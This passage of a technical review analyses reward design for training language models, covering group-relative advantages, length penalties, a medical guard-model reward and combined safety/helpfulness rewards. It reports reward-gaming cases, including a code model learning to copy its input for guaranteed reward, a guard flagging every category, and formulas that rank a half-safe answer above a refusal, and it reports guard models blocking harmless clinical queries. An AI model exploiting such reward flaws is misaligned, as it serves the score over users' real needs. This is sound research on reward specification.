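|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.55 | +0.63 | −0.75 |
| 2r − 1 | +1.00 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
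| GRPO with the σ shortcut | +1.44 | +0.59 | −0.69 |
| MaxRL | +2.08 | +0.85 | −1.00 |
| ODRPO, dividing by σ | +1.47 | +0.54 | −0.70 |
| ODRPO, dividing by the mean | +2.20 | +0.60 | −1.00 |

All six reinforce the failure, but ODRPO changes how much credit the failure needs before this happens. With two correct answers and five failures at 0, the remaining failure gets a positive advantage when its credit is above 0.29 under GRPO, 0.31 under ODRPO with σ, and 0.38 under ODRPO with the mean. With five correct answers and two failures at 0, the threshold is slightly lower under ODRPO with σ (0.69) than under GRPO (0.71).

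Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO to handle noisy judges, not to keep failures negative. They had a 30-billion-parameter judge score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts 16 times. The median agreement among the 16 rankings was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they consider 0.9 necessary for stable training. A score that is off by one point changes the yes/no result at only one level in ODRPO, whereas in GRPO it shifts the mean and standard deviation used to compute every advantage in the group.

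They trained two models on general prompts and averaged three benchmarks, covering factual grounding, conversation and instruction following:

| Model | Estimator | Original | With ODRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaxRL | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MaxRL | 43.8 | 45.2 |

These results use the better of two schemes that give more weight to levels that about half the group passes. Without weights, the first ODRPO score was 47.8, so the split itself accounts for most of that gain. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences of about one point could be due to chance. ODRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, which is modest evidence in its favor.

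The experiment also provides little evidence about partial credit for failures, because the judge was instructed to give the lowest score to any answer that broke a basic requirement, such as factual accuracy. If the judge complied, all such failures received the same score and none could exceed the group mean.

Patel and colleagues prove that neither GRPO nor MaxRL follows the gradient of a single objective when rewards take more than two values. Their counterexample uses groups of two and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Unweighted ODRPO does have an objective, which is a sum of one term per level. Each term increases with the probability of passing that level. This guarantee doesn't cover the best-scoring version, because its weights depend on the group's median and the trainer normalizes advantages across the batch.

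*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to continuous rewards by maximizing the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold. Its method, TailRL, splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Subtracting the group's average credit gives the same advantages as unweighted ODRPO with division by the mean, apart from a factor of G.

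Their maze experiment shows that a model can still learn when training reinforces some failures. Paths that missed the goal earned partial credit for ending near it, and only a shortest path earned 1. Some starting models found a shortest path in one of 10,000 rollouts, so 0.16% of groups of 16 rollouts contained one. TailRL still learned when starting from these models, while GRPO did not do so reliably. Both methods reinforced the better failures, so TailRL probably did better because it gives extra weight to rewards that few rollouts reach.

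That weight can also reduce the share of correct answers. In a second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow programs, earning 0 for a wrong program and the speedup factor for a correct one. The model trained with GRPO learned to copy the input, which is always correct and earns 1. The model trained with TailRL reached a mean reward of 2.92, but a smaller share of its programs were correct than with GRPO.

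A made-up group of eight programs suggests why. Suppose one program runs eight times faster, three are correct copies that run no faster, and four are wrong. Subtracting the mean gives the copies −0.38 and the wrong programs −1.38. TailRL gives them −0.75 and −1, so it penalizes a correct copy three quarters as hard as a wrong program. This suits a developer who samples many programs and keeps the fastest, but not a user who runs the first program the model writes. The best of 1,024 samples averaged a speedup of 7.7 with TailRL, against 0.98 with GRPO.

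### Bias from leaving out unanimous groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also starts from 0/1 rewards. It compares the sampled advantage, r − μ, where μ is the group's mean reward, with r − p, where p is the model's true success rate. The difference averages zero over all groups, but the main theorem covers only groups that contain both passes and failures. In those groups, the sampled advantage is on average too low if p is below 50%, too high if p is above 50%, and correct if p is exactly 50%.

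On a hard prompt, most unanimous groups are all-fail groups, so leaving out unanimous groups raises the average group mean. With a success rate p of 10% and a group size G of eight, the mean of a mixed group averages 17.6%. If p is below 1/G, the sampled advantage in a mixed group is always too low, because a single success is enough to raise the group mean to 1/G.

It follows that correct answers to hard prompts are underweighted. In the same example, their average advantage is 0.79 instead of 0.90. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from using the group mean as the baseline, which harmlessly scales the advantage by 7/8. Leaving out unanimous groups also doesn't change the direction of a prompt's average update. Their update is zero anyway, so removing them only makes the average larger.

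The proposed correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy across batches. If a group's mean is below the estimate, HA-DW strengthens positive advantages and weakens negative ones, and it does the opposite for groups above the estimate. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, or to 48.0% when both methods generated the same number of tokens. The bias changes the average update only slightly, so the gain may come from the extra emphasis on rare successes.

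Less of the theory holds for continuous rewards. Two answers almost never earn the same reward, so a trainer that drops only groups with identical rewards drops almost none, and the bias disappears. It returns if the trainer requires a minimum spread between the highest and lowest reward. The paper then proves the direction of the bias only when the expected reward is within a certain distance of 0 or 1, equal to the required spread divided by the group size G. For a spread of 0.1 and groups of eight, the expected reward must be at most 0.0125 or at least 0.9875. Between these limits, the direction depends on the distribution of rewards, although in calculations with bell-shaped reward distributions the bias grew as the mean moved away from 0.5.

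With partial credit on a few fixed levels, the direction of the bias can reverse. Suppose a model never solves a prompt but earns 0.4 credit in 90% of attempts and 0 in the rest. Its expected reward is 0.36, so by the binary rule the sampled advantages should be too low. But a group of two with unequal rewards always has a mean of 0.2, which makes them too high. The failed answer with 0.4 credit gets an advantage of +0.2 instead of +0.04, five times the correct value. If HA-DW's running estimate is 0.5, its correction for rare successes multiplies this advantage by a further 1.35 and the other answer's negative advantage by 0.74, before a constant factor that applies to both.

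## Length penalties added to graded quality scores

Even a reward that scores quality well can produce advantages with the wrong sign if the developer adds a second goal to it. The most common second goal is brevity, because training on a quality score tends to make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B for chat with plain GRPO increased its average answer length on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

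Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a length term reverses the sign of the advantage an output would get from its quality score alone. They applied the same length rule to graded scores and to pass/fail versions of those scores, and found about 40 times as many reversals with the graded scores.

### How a bonus for one output changes the others

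Let rᵢ be an output's quality score and δᵢ the amount the length term adds to it. Bars mark group means. Without division by σ, the advantage becomes

A′ᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) + (δᵢ − δ̄)

An output that gets no bonus has δᵢ = 0, but its advantage still falls by the average bonus δ̄. If its score was above the group mean by less than δ̄, its advantage turns negative.

Suppose a trainer adds 0.12 to the reward of the shortest of four outputs. The last column shows the same calculation with the two higher scores replaced by 1 and the two lower ones by 0.

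| Output | Tokens | Score | Advantage, score only | Advantage with bonus | Pass/fail advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.47 |
| B | 900 | 0.62 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| C | 500 | 0.58 | −0.02 | +0.07 | −0.41 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.53 |

With graded scores, the bonus reverses the signs of two advantages. C rises above the mean because of its own bonus, and B falls below it although its reward did not change. With pass/fail scores, every output starts 0.5 away from the mean, so a bonus of 0.12 is too small to reverse the sign of any advantage.

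The shift in B's advantage does little harm on average, because the average bonus acts as part of the baseline. The bonus does change the goal of training, because it makes C worth as much as A.

### The same outputs under graded and pass/fail scores

Weng and colleagues tested GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), the length rule that Li and colleagues proposed. It multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with the output's length L:

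r̂ᵢ = rᵢ / (1 + αLᵢ/L̄)

At α = 0.3, an output of average length keeps 77% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 62.5%. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by the length penalty so that a model can't compensate for a bad answer by keeping it short, since an answer worth 0 stays at 0. But long outputs lose a larger share of their reward than short ones, so an advantage can change sign.

The test used stored rollouts from steps 100 to 900 of earlier training runs, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The graded scores came from three sources:

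- a reward model, with its scores converted to values between 0 and 1
- a rubric judge, a language model that marks each criterion for a prompt as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0), after which the trainer takes a weighted average
- a language model that rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, divided by 10

The two judges follow the design in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, an earlier paper by some of the same team.

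Weng and colleagues converted each set of scores to 0/1 rewards in four ways. One gave a 1 to every output above the group mean, and the others gave a 1 to the top 25%, 50% or 75% of the group. They then applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to the graded scores and to each 0/1 version, and compared each advantage before and after GR³ within the same version. They counted a reversal only when an advantage switched between positive and negative, not when it changed to or from zero.

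| Source of scores | Reversals, graded | Reversals, 0/1 (average of four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Rubric judge | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Whole-answer judge | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

The GR³ formula explains most of the gap. Suppose GR³ reduces the group's mean reward to about 77% of its original value. With pass/fail rewards, if half the outputs pass, a passing output gets a negative advantage only when it is more than five times the average length. A failing output's reward stays at 0, so it can't rise above the mean. With graded scores, an output that scores 0.62 in a group averaging 0.60 gets a negative advantage when it is only about 14% longer than average.

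The three graded rates are not directly comparable because the rollouts for the reward model came from a run already trained with GR³, while those for the two judges came from runs without length control.

The rates also depend on α. Weng and colleagues needed an α of 0.3 to shorten answers by about 30%. Li and colleagues, who designed GR³, used 0.33 for math and code but only 0.00133 for chat, less than a two-hundredth of Weng's value. Weng's rates therefore describe GR³ with a much stronger length penalty than its designers used for chat.

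GR³'s safeguard doesn't prevent these reversals. Li and colleagues recommend the largest α at which a top-scoring output of average length would keep a non-negative advantage in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, every α up to 0.6 met this condition. However, the condition doesn't cover good outputs that are longer than average or score only slightly above the mean.

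### Reversals in real pass/fail training

The low rates for 0/1 rewards may understate the risk of reversals in pass/fail training. Three of the four conversions fix the pass rate at 25%, 50% or 75%, and the fourth usually puts it near half. In real training, nearly all the answers in some groups are correct. If 15 of 16 outputs pass, the same approximation gives a correct output a negative advantage once it is about 29% longer than average. Li and colleagues show that if all outputs earn the top reward, those longer than average get a negative advantage however small α is. They therefore drop such groups.

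*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) derives the threshold for a simpler rule. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it is longer, while a wrong answer earns 0. At a pass rate of p, the group's mean reward is 0.75p, so long correct answers get a negative advantage once p exceeds 2/3. In a group of 16, this happens when at least 11 answers are correct.

Vollmer applied this rule to a 10-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78, as more groups crossed the threshold. Vollmer attributes the drop to the reversals. Later models were trained with a fix that sets a correct answer's advantage to zero whenever it would be negative. But Vollmer did not repeat the original run with the fix, so the cause is unconfirmed.

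A strong penalty can also reverse an advantage's sign at lower pass rates. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct answers out of six. The penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, which moves the longest correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17.

Some remedies for pass/fail rewards don't carry over to graded ones. *SmartThinker* (2026) limits the length coefficient in each group so that even the longest correct answer keeps a non-negative advantage. The limit is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so it falls as the pass rate rises. With graded scores, the limit would have to keep the advantage non-negative even for outputs that score barely above the mean, which would often force the coefficient close to zero.

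In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compare lengths only among correct answers and penalize length more when the pass rate is high. Weng and colleagues object that graded scores have no success threshold for selecting those answers. Two high-scoring answers may also differ in quality, so they can't be ranked by length alone.

### Correcting only the reversed advantages

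To test whether reversals harm the trained model, Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ at α = 0.3 and the reward model. In three more runs, they changed an advantage only if GR³ had reversed its sign. They evaluated the models on instruction following, hard chat prompts and creative writing. Training on quality alone had raised the average score from 20.5 to 32.0. The table shows how much of that gain each run kept. Length reductions are relative to the model trained on quality alone.

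| Treatment of reversed advantages | Quality gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| Set to zero | 86.8% | 32.5% |
| Original sign restored, GR³'s magnitude kept | 83.6% | 30.9% |
| Original advantage fully restored | 80.0% | 31.4% |

All three corrections kept more of the gain. The answers were slightly longer in two of the runs, but the extra length explains only one or two percentage points, judging by the results for weaker settings of GR³.

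The size of the improvement is uncertain. Setting reversed advantages to zero raised the average benchmark score by about 1.3 points. The uncorrected result is an average of three runs with different random seeds. Based on the published scores, those runs kept about 72%, 74% and 80% of the gain. Full restoration therefore did no better than the best uncorrected run, and the paper reports no repeated runs for the corrections.

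If losing the original direction caused the harm, it is also odd that restoring it didn't help more than deleting the update. The experiment supports the claim that reversals contribute to the loss of quality, but it doesn't show how.

### How QGLAS preserves the signs

Weng and colleagues propose Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), which adds the length bonus after computing the advantages:

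1. The trainer subtracts the group's mean quality score from each score. These differences are the quality advantages.
2. It averages the lengths of the outputs with a positive advantage.
3. Each of these outputs that is shorter than that average gets a coefficient h. An output 10% shorter gets 0.2, and one at least 50% shorter gets the maximum of 1.
4. The trainer adds λh to the advantage of each such output and leaves all other advantages unchanged.

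The sign guarantee follows directly. A positive advantage can only grow, and a zero or negative one stays the same.

The strength λ varies between groups. Let s be the gap between the top score and the 25th percentile, and s₊ the gap between the highest and lowest scores among outputs with a positive advantage. In the main experiments,

λ = s × [0.3 + 0.3(1 − s₊/s)]

where the ratio s₊/s is capped at 1. If the good outputs have nearly equal scores, the factor in brackets is close to 0.6 and brevity counts for more. If their scores differ widely, it falls toward 0.3.

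In the four-output example, A and B have positive advantages and average 1,000 tokens. B is 10% shorter, so h = 0.2. The score gaps are s = 0.14 and s₊ = 0.08, which gives λ = 0.06 and a bonus of 0.012. B's advantage rises from +0.02 to +0.032. C is the shortest output but gets no bonus because its score is below the mean.

QGLAS can still change the order of good outputs. With the reward model, it reversed the order of 3.5% of pairs in which both outputs had positive advantages. The rate was 12.3% among the 20% of pairs with the closest advantages and zero among the 20% with advantages furthest apart. Long, good outputs can also become less frequent without getting a negative advantage, because shorter ones gain probability faster.

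As with CoRPO, subtracting the group average afterwards can undo the guarantee. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this for a related rule, under which a conflicting secondary advantage can shrink the main advantage but never reverse it. The subtraction still leaves every output the main goal favors ahead of every output it disfavors.

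### Why preserving signs is not enough

With Qwen3-4B, QGLAS kept 102.0% of the quality gain while shortening answers by 32.4%. GRLC, a length-control method from NVIDIA that also changes the reward before the trainer computes advantages, kept 74.9% at a similar length. QGLAS beat GR³ by two to four points on the average benchmark score with each of three seeds. With the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, trained once per method, QGLAS kept 98.4% of the gain, compared with 70.2% for GR³ and 68.3% for GRLC.

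Weng and colleagues then removed parts of QGLAS one at a time. They adjusted the first three variants below so that their answers were about as long as those from QGLAS, and measured reversals separately on stored rollouts.

| Version | Reversals | Quality gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full QGLAS | 0% | 102.0% | 32.4% |
| Bonus added to the reward | 0.99% | 87.9% | 32.5% |
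| Long outputs penalized as well | 2.71% | 83.4% | 33.9% |
| Below-average outputs eligible for the bonus | 3.80% | 74.6% | 33.5% |
| Same strength λ in every group | 0% | 82.0% | 30.2% |

Using the same strength in every group preserved every sign but kept less of the gain than two versions that reversed some signs. Fixing only s₊ or only s also preserved every sign and kept 88.9% and 84.7% of the gain, respectively. Adapting the strength is not enough by itself either. A version that did so but dropped all the restrictions on which responses get a bonus kept only 60.0%.

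The effect of adding the bonus to the reward is harder to explain. By the baseline argument, that change should barely affect the average update, yet the share of the gain that was kept fell by 14 percentage points. Sign-dependent clipping could account for part of the drop. Chance could too, because the paper reports repeated training runs only for the main comparison.

The measure of quality also depends heavily on one benchmark, creative writing. Quality-only training raised Qwen3-4B's score on it from 16.5 to 48.2, which accounts for about nine tenths of the model's average gain. QGLAS exceeds 100% because it scored 2.3 points higher than quality-only training on creative writing, though it scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks.

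### When the quality score is wrong

These experiments count a reversal when the sign of an answer's advantage disagrees with its quality score, which may itself be wrong. If a wrong answer scores above the group mean, QGLAS keeps its advantage positive and increases it if the answer is short. If GR³ makes the same answer's advantage negative, that counts as a reversal even though the negative sign is correct. A developer could also track the reversal rate during training, but it wouldn't show how often wrong answers are reinforced.

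Weng and colleagues don't claim that preserving signs guarantees good results. They treat quality-only training as the reference that length control should disturb as little as possible, and say that fixing a poor quality score is a separate problem.

On the instruction-following benchmark, where a program checks the answers, training on the reward model's scores alone lowered Qwen3-4B from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash from 53.0 to 40.1. With QGLAS, which used the same scores, each model ended about one point lower still. When the rubric judge supplied the scores instead, Qwen3-4B rose to 33.1 without length control and 33.4 with QGLAS.

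## A medical guard model paid for naming the right risks

Preserving the sign of a quality score does not help when the score ranks a wrong answer above a right one. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula of a reward that can do this, so we can work out where these inversions occur and what would remove them.

The reward trains a guard model, a classifier that labels another language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. A guard model can err by passing something harmful (a miss) or by blocking something harmless (a false alarm). In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guards each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but one also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries and the other 1.3%.

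### Why developers enrich a verdict-only reward

A verdict is easy to check, so a 0/1 reward is the obvious choice. *RSafe* (2025) rewards only the right verdict and the right format. But because there are only two possible verdicts, the answers in a group often agree, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. *C-Instrument* (2026), which trains a guard this way, drops such groups.

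A verdict-only reward also doesn't teach the model which rule a prompt breaks. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with RSafe's recipe, and the model gave the right verdict 84% of the time but the right risk category only 22% of the time. A prompt that listed the safety policies and asked for a category raised category accuracy to 66%. Rewarding the category as well raised it to 74%, and adding a round of supervised training beforehand raised it to 78%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, adding the category reward without the supervised round lowered category accuracy from 67% to 54%.

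Rewarding a guard model for more than its verdict brings its own risks. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a reward for using the right keywords. With that reward, a model could label a query harmful, argue that it was harmless, and still score highly. The paper's final model used a binary reward.

### The reward, term by term

The MedGuardBench guard reads a proposed prescription and a patient profile with 20 fields. It explains its reasoning, marks each of 17 risk categories as true or false, and gives a verdict. By definition, a prescription is safe only if no category applies. In one example, a man on warfarin also takes aspirin, so the right answer is "unsafe" with flags for drug interaction and bleeding. His shellfish allergy should raise no flag.

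Khosravi and colleagues score each answer as

R = 0.5·[verdict right] + γC + B − Ω

- **C** is the credit for risk categories. If the case tests one decisive risk, C is 1.5 for getting that flag right plus 0.5 times the F1 score on the other flags. For safe cases and cases with several risks, C is 1.5 times the F1 score on all flags. F1 combines the share of raised flags that are right with the share of true risks that the model flagged. It is 1 if there was nothing to flag and the model flagged nothing, and 0 if only one of the two sets is empty.
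- **γ** is 1 if the verdict is right and 0.25 if it is wrong.
- **B** adds 0.2 for an answer that fills in all 17 flags. It adds another 0.3 if the verdict and the decisive flag are both right and the risk is among the three that the model found hardest in validation.
- **Ω** is the sum of the penalties: 1.0 for calling an unsafe case safe, 0.3 for each false flag, another 0.3 if the verdict and the flags disagree, and at most 0.1 for excessive length.

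The totals below follow from this formula but do not appear in the paper. They assume a complete answer of normal length and exclude the bonus for hard categories.

| Case | Answer | Verdict | γC | B | Ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, one risk | "Unsafe", right flag | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | **2.7** |
| | "Unsafe", right flag and one false flag | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **1.9** |
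| | "Unsafe", one false flag only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.4** |
| | "Unsafe", five false flags only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | **−0.8** |
| | "Safe", right flag | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | **−0.6** |
| | "Safe", no flags | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 1.0 | **−0.675** |
| Safe | "Safe", no flags | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | **2.2** |
| | "Safe", one false flag | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.1** |
| | "Safe", two false flags | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **−0.2** |
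| | "Unsafe", no flags | 0 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.275** |
| | "Unsafe", one false flag | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **−0.1** |

### Where a wrong verdict beats a right one

The gate γ prevents the most worrying inversion. Without it, a model that flagged the decisive risk but called the prescription safe would score 0.9, more than the 0.4 for a right verdict with one false flag. The gate lowers the 0.9 to −0.6.

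Three order inversions remain:

- On a safe case, "unsafe" with no flags (0.275) beats "safe" with one false flag (0.1).
- On a safe case, "unsafe" with one false flag (−0.1) beats "safe" with two (−0.2).
- On an unsafe case with one risk, a plain miss (−0.675) beats a right verdict with five false flags and the true risk unflagged (−0.8).

The first two are probably rare, because each requires a verdict that contradicts the answer's flags. In the supervised training before GRPO, every example's verdict follows from its flags, and the model writes the flags first. Khosravi and colleagues do not report how often contradictions occur.

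The third is not contradictory, but it requires five false flags and no correct one. In a test on 780 real patients with known hazards, the models trained with this reward raised between 2.2 and 2.9 flags on average. Answers with five false flags should therefore be uncommon, though they may have been more common earlier in development.

The highest reward always goes to a fully right answer, so these inversions can mislead a model only while it is still making mistakes.

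A sign inversion is more likely, because it requires only consistent answers. Suppose all eight answers call a safe prescription unsafe. Five raise two false flags and score −0.4 each, and three raise one and score −0.1 each. The mean is −0.29, so each of the three gets an advantage of +0.19 before scaling, and GRPO reinforces a false alarm. Khosravi and colleagues selected cases on which the model's earlier answers disagreed or were all wrong, so training includes such groups by design.

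They also prevent this in some groups. When the answers in a group are unanimous and score below the maximum, the trainer replaces the worst one with a reference answer that earns the maximum. If eight answers all earn −0.1 on a safe case, the replacement raises the mean to +0.19, and the seven remaining false alarms each get an advantage of −0.29. About 5% of groups receive a reference answer.

### Two penalties added during development

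The first version of the reward had no penalties for missed unsafe cases or false flags. Khosravi and colleagues added both after an initial run in which the model caught fewer unsafe cases and flagged categories indiscriminately. They based the decision on training and validation results, without using the test set.

If the other terms were the same in that first run, the formula suggests why both problems arose. On an unsafe case with one risk, the reward was 2.7 for flagging only the right risk, 2.2 for flagging it along with any number of wrong ones, and 0.7 for flagging only a wrong one. A model less than 75% sure which risk applied would therefore get a higher reward on average by flagging all 17 categories. The new penalty lowers the reward for flagging all 17 from 2.2 to −2.6.

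The drop in recall, the share of unsafe cases that the model catches, has a similar explanation. Under the first reward, a model that would name the wrong risk gained 0.375 by raising the alarm instead of staying silent on an unsafe case, and lost 2.0 by doing so on a safe one. Raising the alarm therefore increased its expected reward only if the case had at least an 84% chance of being unsafe. The new penalties lower that threshold to 68%. For a model that can name the right risk, the threshold falls from 46% to 41%.

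The false-flag penalty also caused all three order inversions. Without it, every right verdict scores at least 0.125 above every wrong one on the same case, as long as the answers are complete and equally long. The penalty has no upper limit, so enough false flags can outweigh any fixed reward for the verdict.

### What the trained models did

Khosravi and colleagues first fine-tuned 12 models on worked explanations and then trained each of them further in two separate ways. One was GRPO with this reward and the reference answers. The other was Context Unrolling, a second round of supervised training in which the model writes down the evidence for each category before flagging it. The test set has 379 unsafe and 350 safe cases, all involving drugs that the models had not seen in training. Averaged over the 12 models, the published results are:

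| Training | Accuracy | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 89.6% | 95.3% | 16.6% |
| With GRPO | 89.3% | 97.6% | 19.8% |
| With Context Unrolling | 91.9% | 96.4% | 12.9% |

With GRPO, ten of the 12 models caught more unsafe cases, but seven blocked more safe ones. ShieldGemma-2B's false alarms rose from 15.4% to 40.1% of safe cases. Qwen3-4B's false alarms fell from 24.6% to 12.9%, but the share of unsafe cases it caught also fell, from 98.4% to 95.5%.

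The reward favors alarms, since a miss scores 3.4 points below a perfect answer and a false alarm with one flag scores 2.3 below. But all 12 models had the same reward, so it can't by itself explain why they moved in different directions. The paper reports no repeated GRPO runs. With 350 safe cases, the standard error of a false-alarm rate near 20% is about two percentage points, and the largest changes are well beyond that.

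Khosravi and colleagues tested the effect of reference answers on only one model, Qwen3-4B. GRPO reached 91.5% accuracy with reference answers but 87.0% without them, which was slightly below fine-tuning alone.

The models got better at naming risks in some categories. The F1 score for allergies and adverse reactions rose for every model, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 43.7 to 68.7. Qwen3-8B's score for tobacco risks fell from 16.7 to 0, though the test set has only eight such cases. Khosravi and colleagues suspect that the false-flag penalty discourages models from flagging rare categories.

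### Why a different baseline cannot repair the order

A baseline lowers both rewards by the same amount, so it can't undo an order inversion. Take the safe case where "safe" with one false flag earns 0.1 and "unsafe" with no flags earns 0.275. Different baselines give these advantages:

| Baseline | "Safe", one false flag (right) | "Unsafe", no flags (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.275 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.075 |
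| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.225 |

The wrong answer, a false alarm, always scores 0.175 higher than the right one. CoRPO, the clipped baseline from Garg and colleagues, can at best make both advantages negative, because any threshold high enough to penalize this wrong answer also penalizes the right one. If the two answers are equally common, the average update still favors the false alarm.

Clipping does correct the signs in the earlier group of eight false alarms. With a threshold of 0, the three answers that scored −0.1 get an advantage of −0.1 instead of +0.19. That group has no order inversion, because any right verdict with no flags would score far above all eight answers.

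### The smallest changes to the reward that would

One option is to raise the verdict's weight from its current 0.5. On a safe case, a correct verdict with n false flags scores higher than "unsafe" with no flags only if the weight exceeds 0.375 + 0.3n, which is 0.675 for one false flag and 0.975 for two. Covering a model that raises all 17 flags would take a weight above 5.475, which is also enough for unsafe cases. At that weight, the credit for naming risks would hardly matter.

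A separate penalty for calling a safe case unsafe could have the same effect on safe cases. It would have to exceed 0.175 to work with one false flag and 4.975 to work with 17. On unsafe cases, the existing penalty for a miss would have to rise from 1.0 to more than 4.5.

A simpler repair is to compute the verdict from the flags instead of having the model output it. Any flag would make the verdict "unsafe", so contradictions could not occur and both inversions on safe cases would disappear. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design in which "safe" is one entry in the list of categories. Its reward gives 0.5 for the right verdict and 0.5 for the right category, but a model can't get the category right and the verdict wrong.

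The inversion on unsafe cases would remain unless the trainer limited the total false-flag penalty. Any limit below 1.375 is enough, so the trainer could stop adding penalties after four false flags, when the total is 1.2. The worst right verdict would then earn −0.5, compared with −0.675 for a miss, but additional false flags would carry no further penalty. Flagging all 17 categories on a case with one risk would earn 1.0, more than the model could expect from naming a single risk it is less than 26% sure of.

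In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) build the gap between right and wrong verdicts into the scores. Their guard judges a text against a list of policies and can choose whether to reason about each one. They argue that a two-valued score can't distinguish reasoning that fixed a mistake from reasoning that was redundant or introduced a mistake. So when the guard reasons, a right verdict earns 0.8, 1.0 or 1.5, and a wrong one earns −0.75 or −1.25.

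This ordering holds only within the correctness score. The trainer normalizes that score separately from the scores for format and for the decision to reason, then combines all three. If they have equal weight and each splits a group in half, every score contributes +1 or −1. A wrong verdict that does well on the other two scores can then total +1, above a right verdict that does badly on both and totals −1.

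## Graded safety rewards for answers to users

A guard model only classifies text, but a model that talks to users must write answers that are both safe and useful. These goals can conflict: a bare refusal is safe but seldom useful, while a detailed answer about household chemicals can help someone clean a bathroom or produce a toxic gas. Developers therefore score safety and usefulness separately and combine the scores into one reward. An order inversion here is an unsafe answer getting a higher reward than a safe one, and a sign inversion is an unsafe answer getting a positive advantage.

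OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues for graded safety rewards. Refusal training strictly divides requests into those to answer and those to refuse, which works badly for dual-use prompts, where the same information can serve harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI's newer reward scores the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct help and indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI found that models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful, and that their remaining failures were less severe.

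### How the combination rule decides the order

Let s be an answer's safety score and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. The trainer could average the two, multiply them, or apply a gate that pays h only if the answer is fully safe. These made-up scores show how the rules differ:

| Answer to a risky prompt | s | h | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, fully helpful | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
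| Half-safe, fully helpful | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refusal with no useful content | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with a brief explanation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average and the product both rank the half-safe answer above the briefly explained refusal, which is an order inversion. Under the product, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 beats every safe answer whose helpfulness is below 0.5. If a group contains one such half-safe answer and seven briefly explained refusals, the mean reward is 0.2375. The half-safe answer gets an advantage of +0.26, which becomes +2.65 after division by σ, and each refusal gets −0.04 before division.

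The product gives the dangerous answer no reward, whereas the average gives it as much as an empty refusal. But the product also gives the empty refusal 0, so it doesn't reward refusing over causing harm. Crediting indirect help reduces both problems. A refusal that offers safe alternatives, with its helpfulness raised to 0.7, outranks the half-safe answer under all three rules.

### Adding the scores

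Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer. On harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades each response on four scores between 0 and 1, and the trainer adds them with equal weights:

- Safety reasoning earns 0.5 for identifying the prompt's risks and 0.5 for containing no harmful detail.
- Non-maliciousness is 0 if the answer is harmful or fails to refuse an unsafe request. It is 0.5 if the answer is safe, and 1 if it is also useful.
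- Consistency measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning.
- Usefulness measures whether the answer offers safe, constructive advice.

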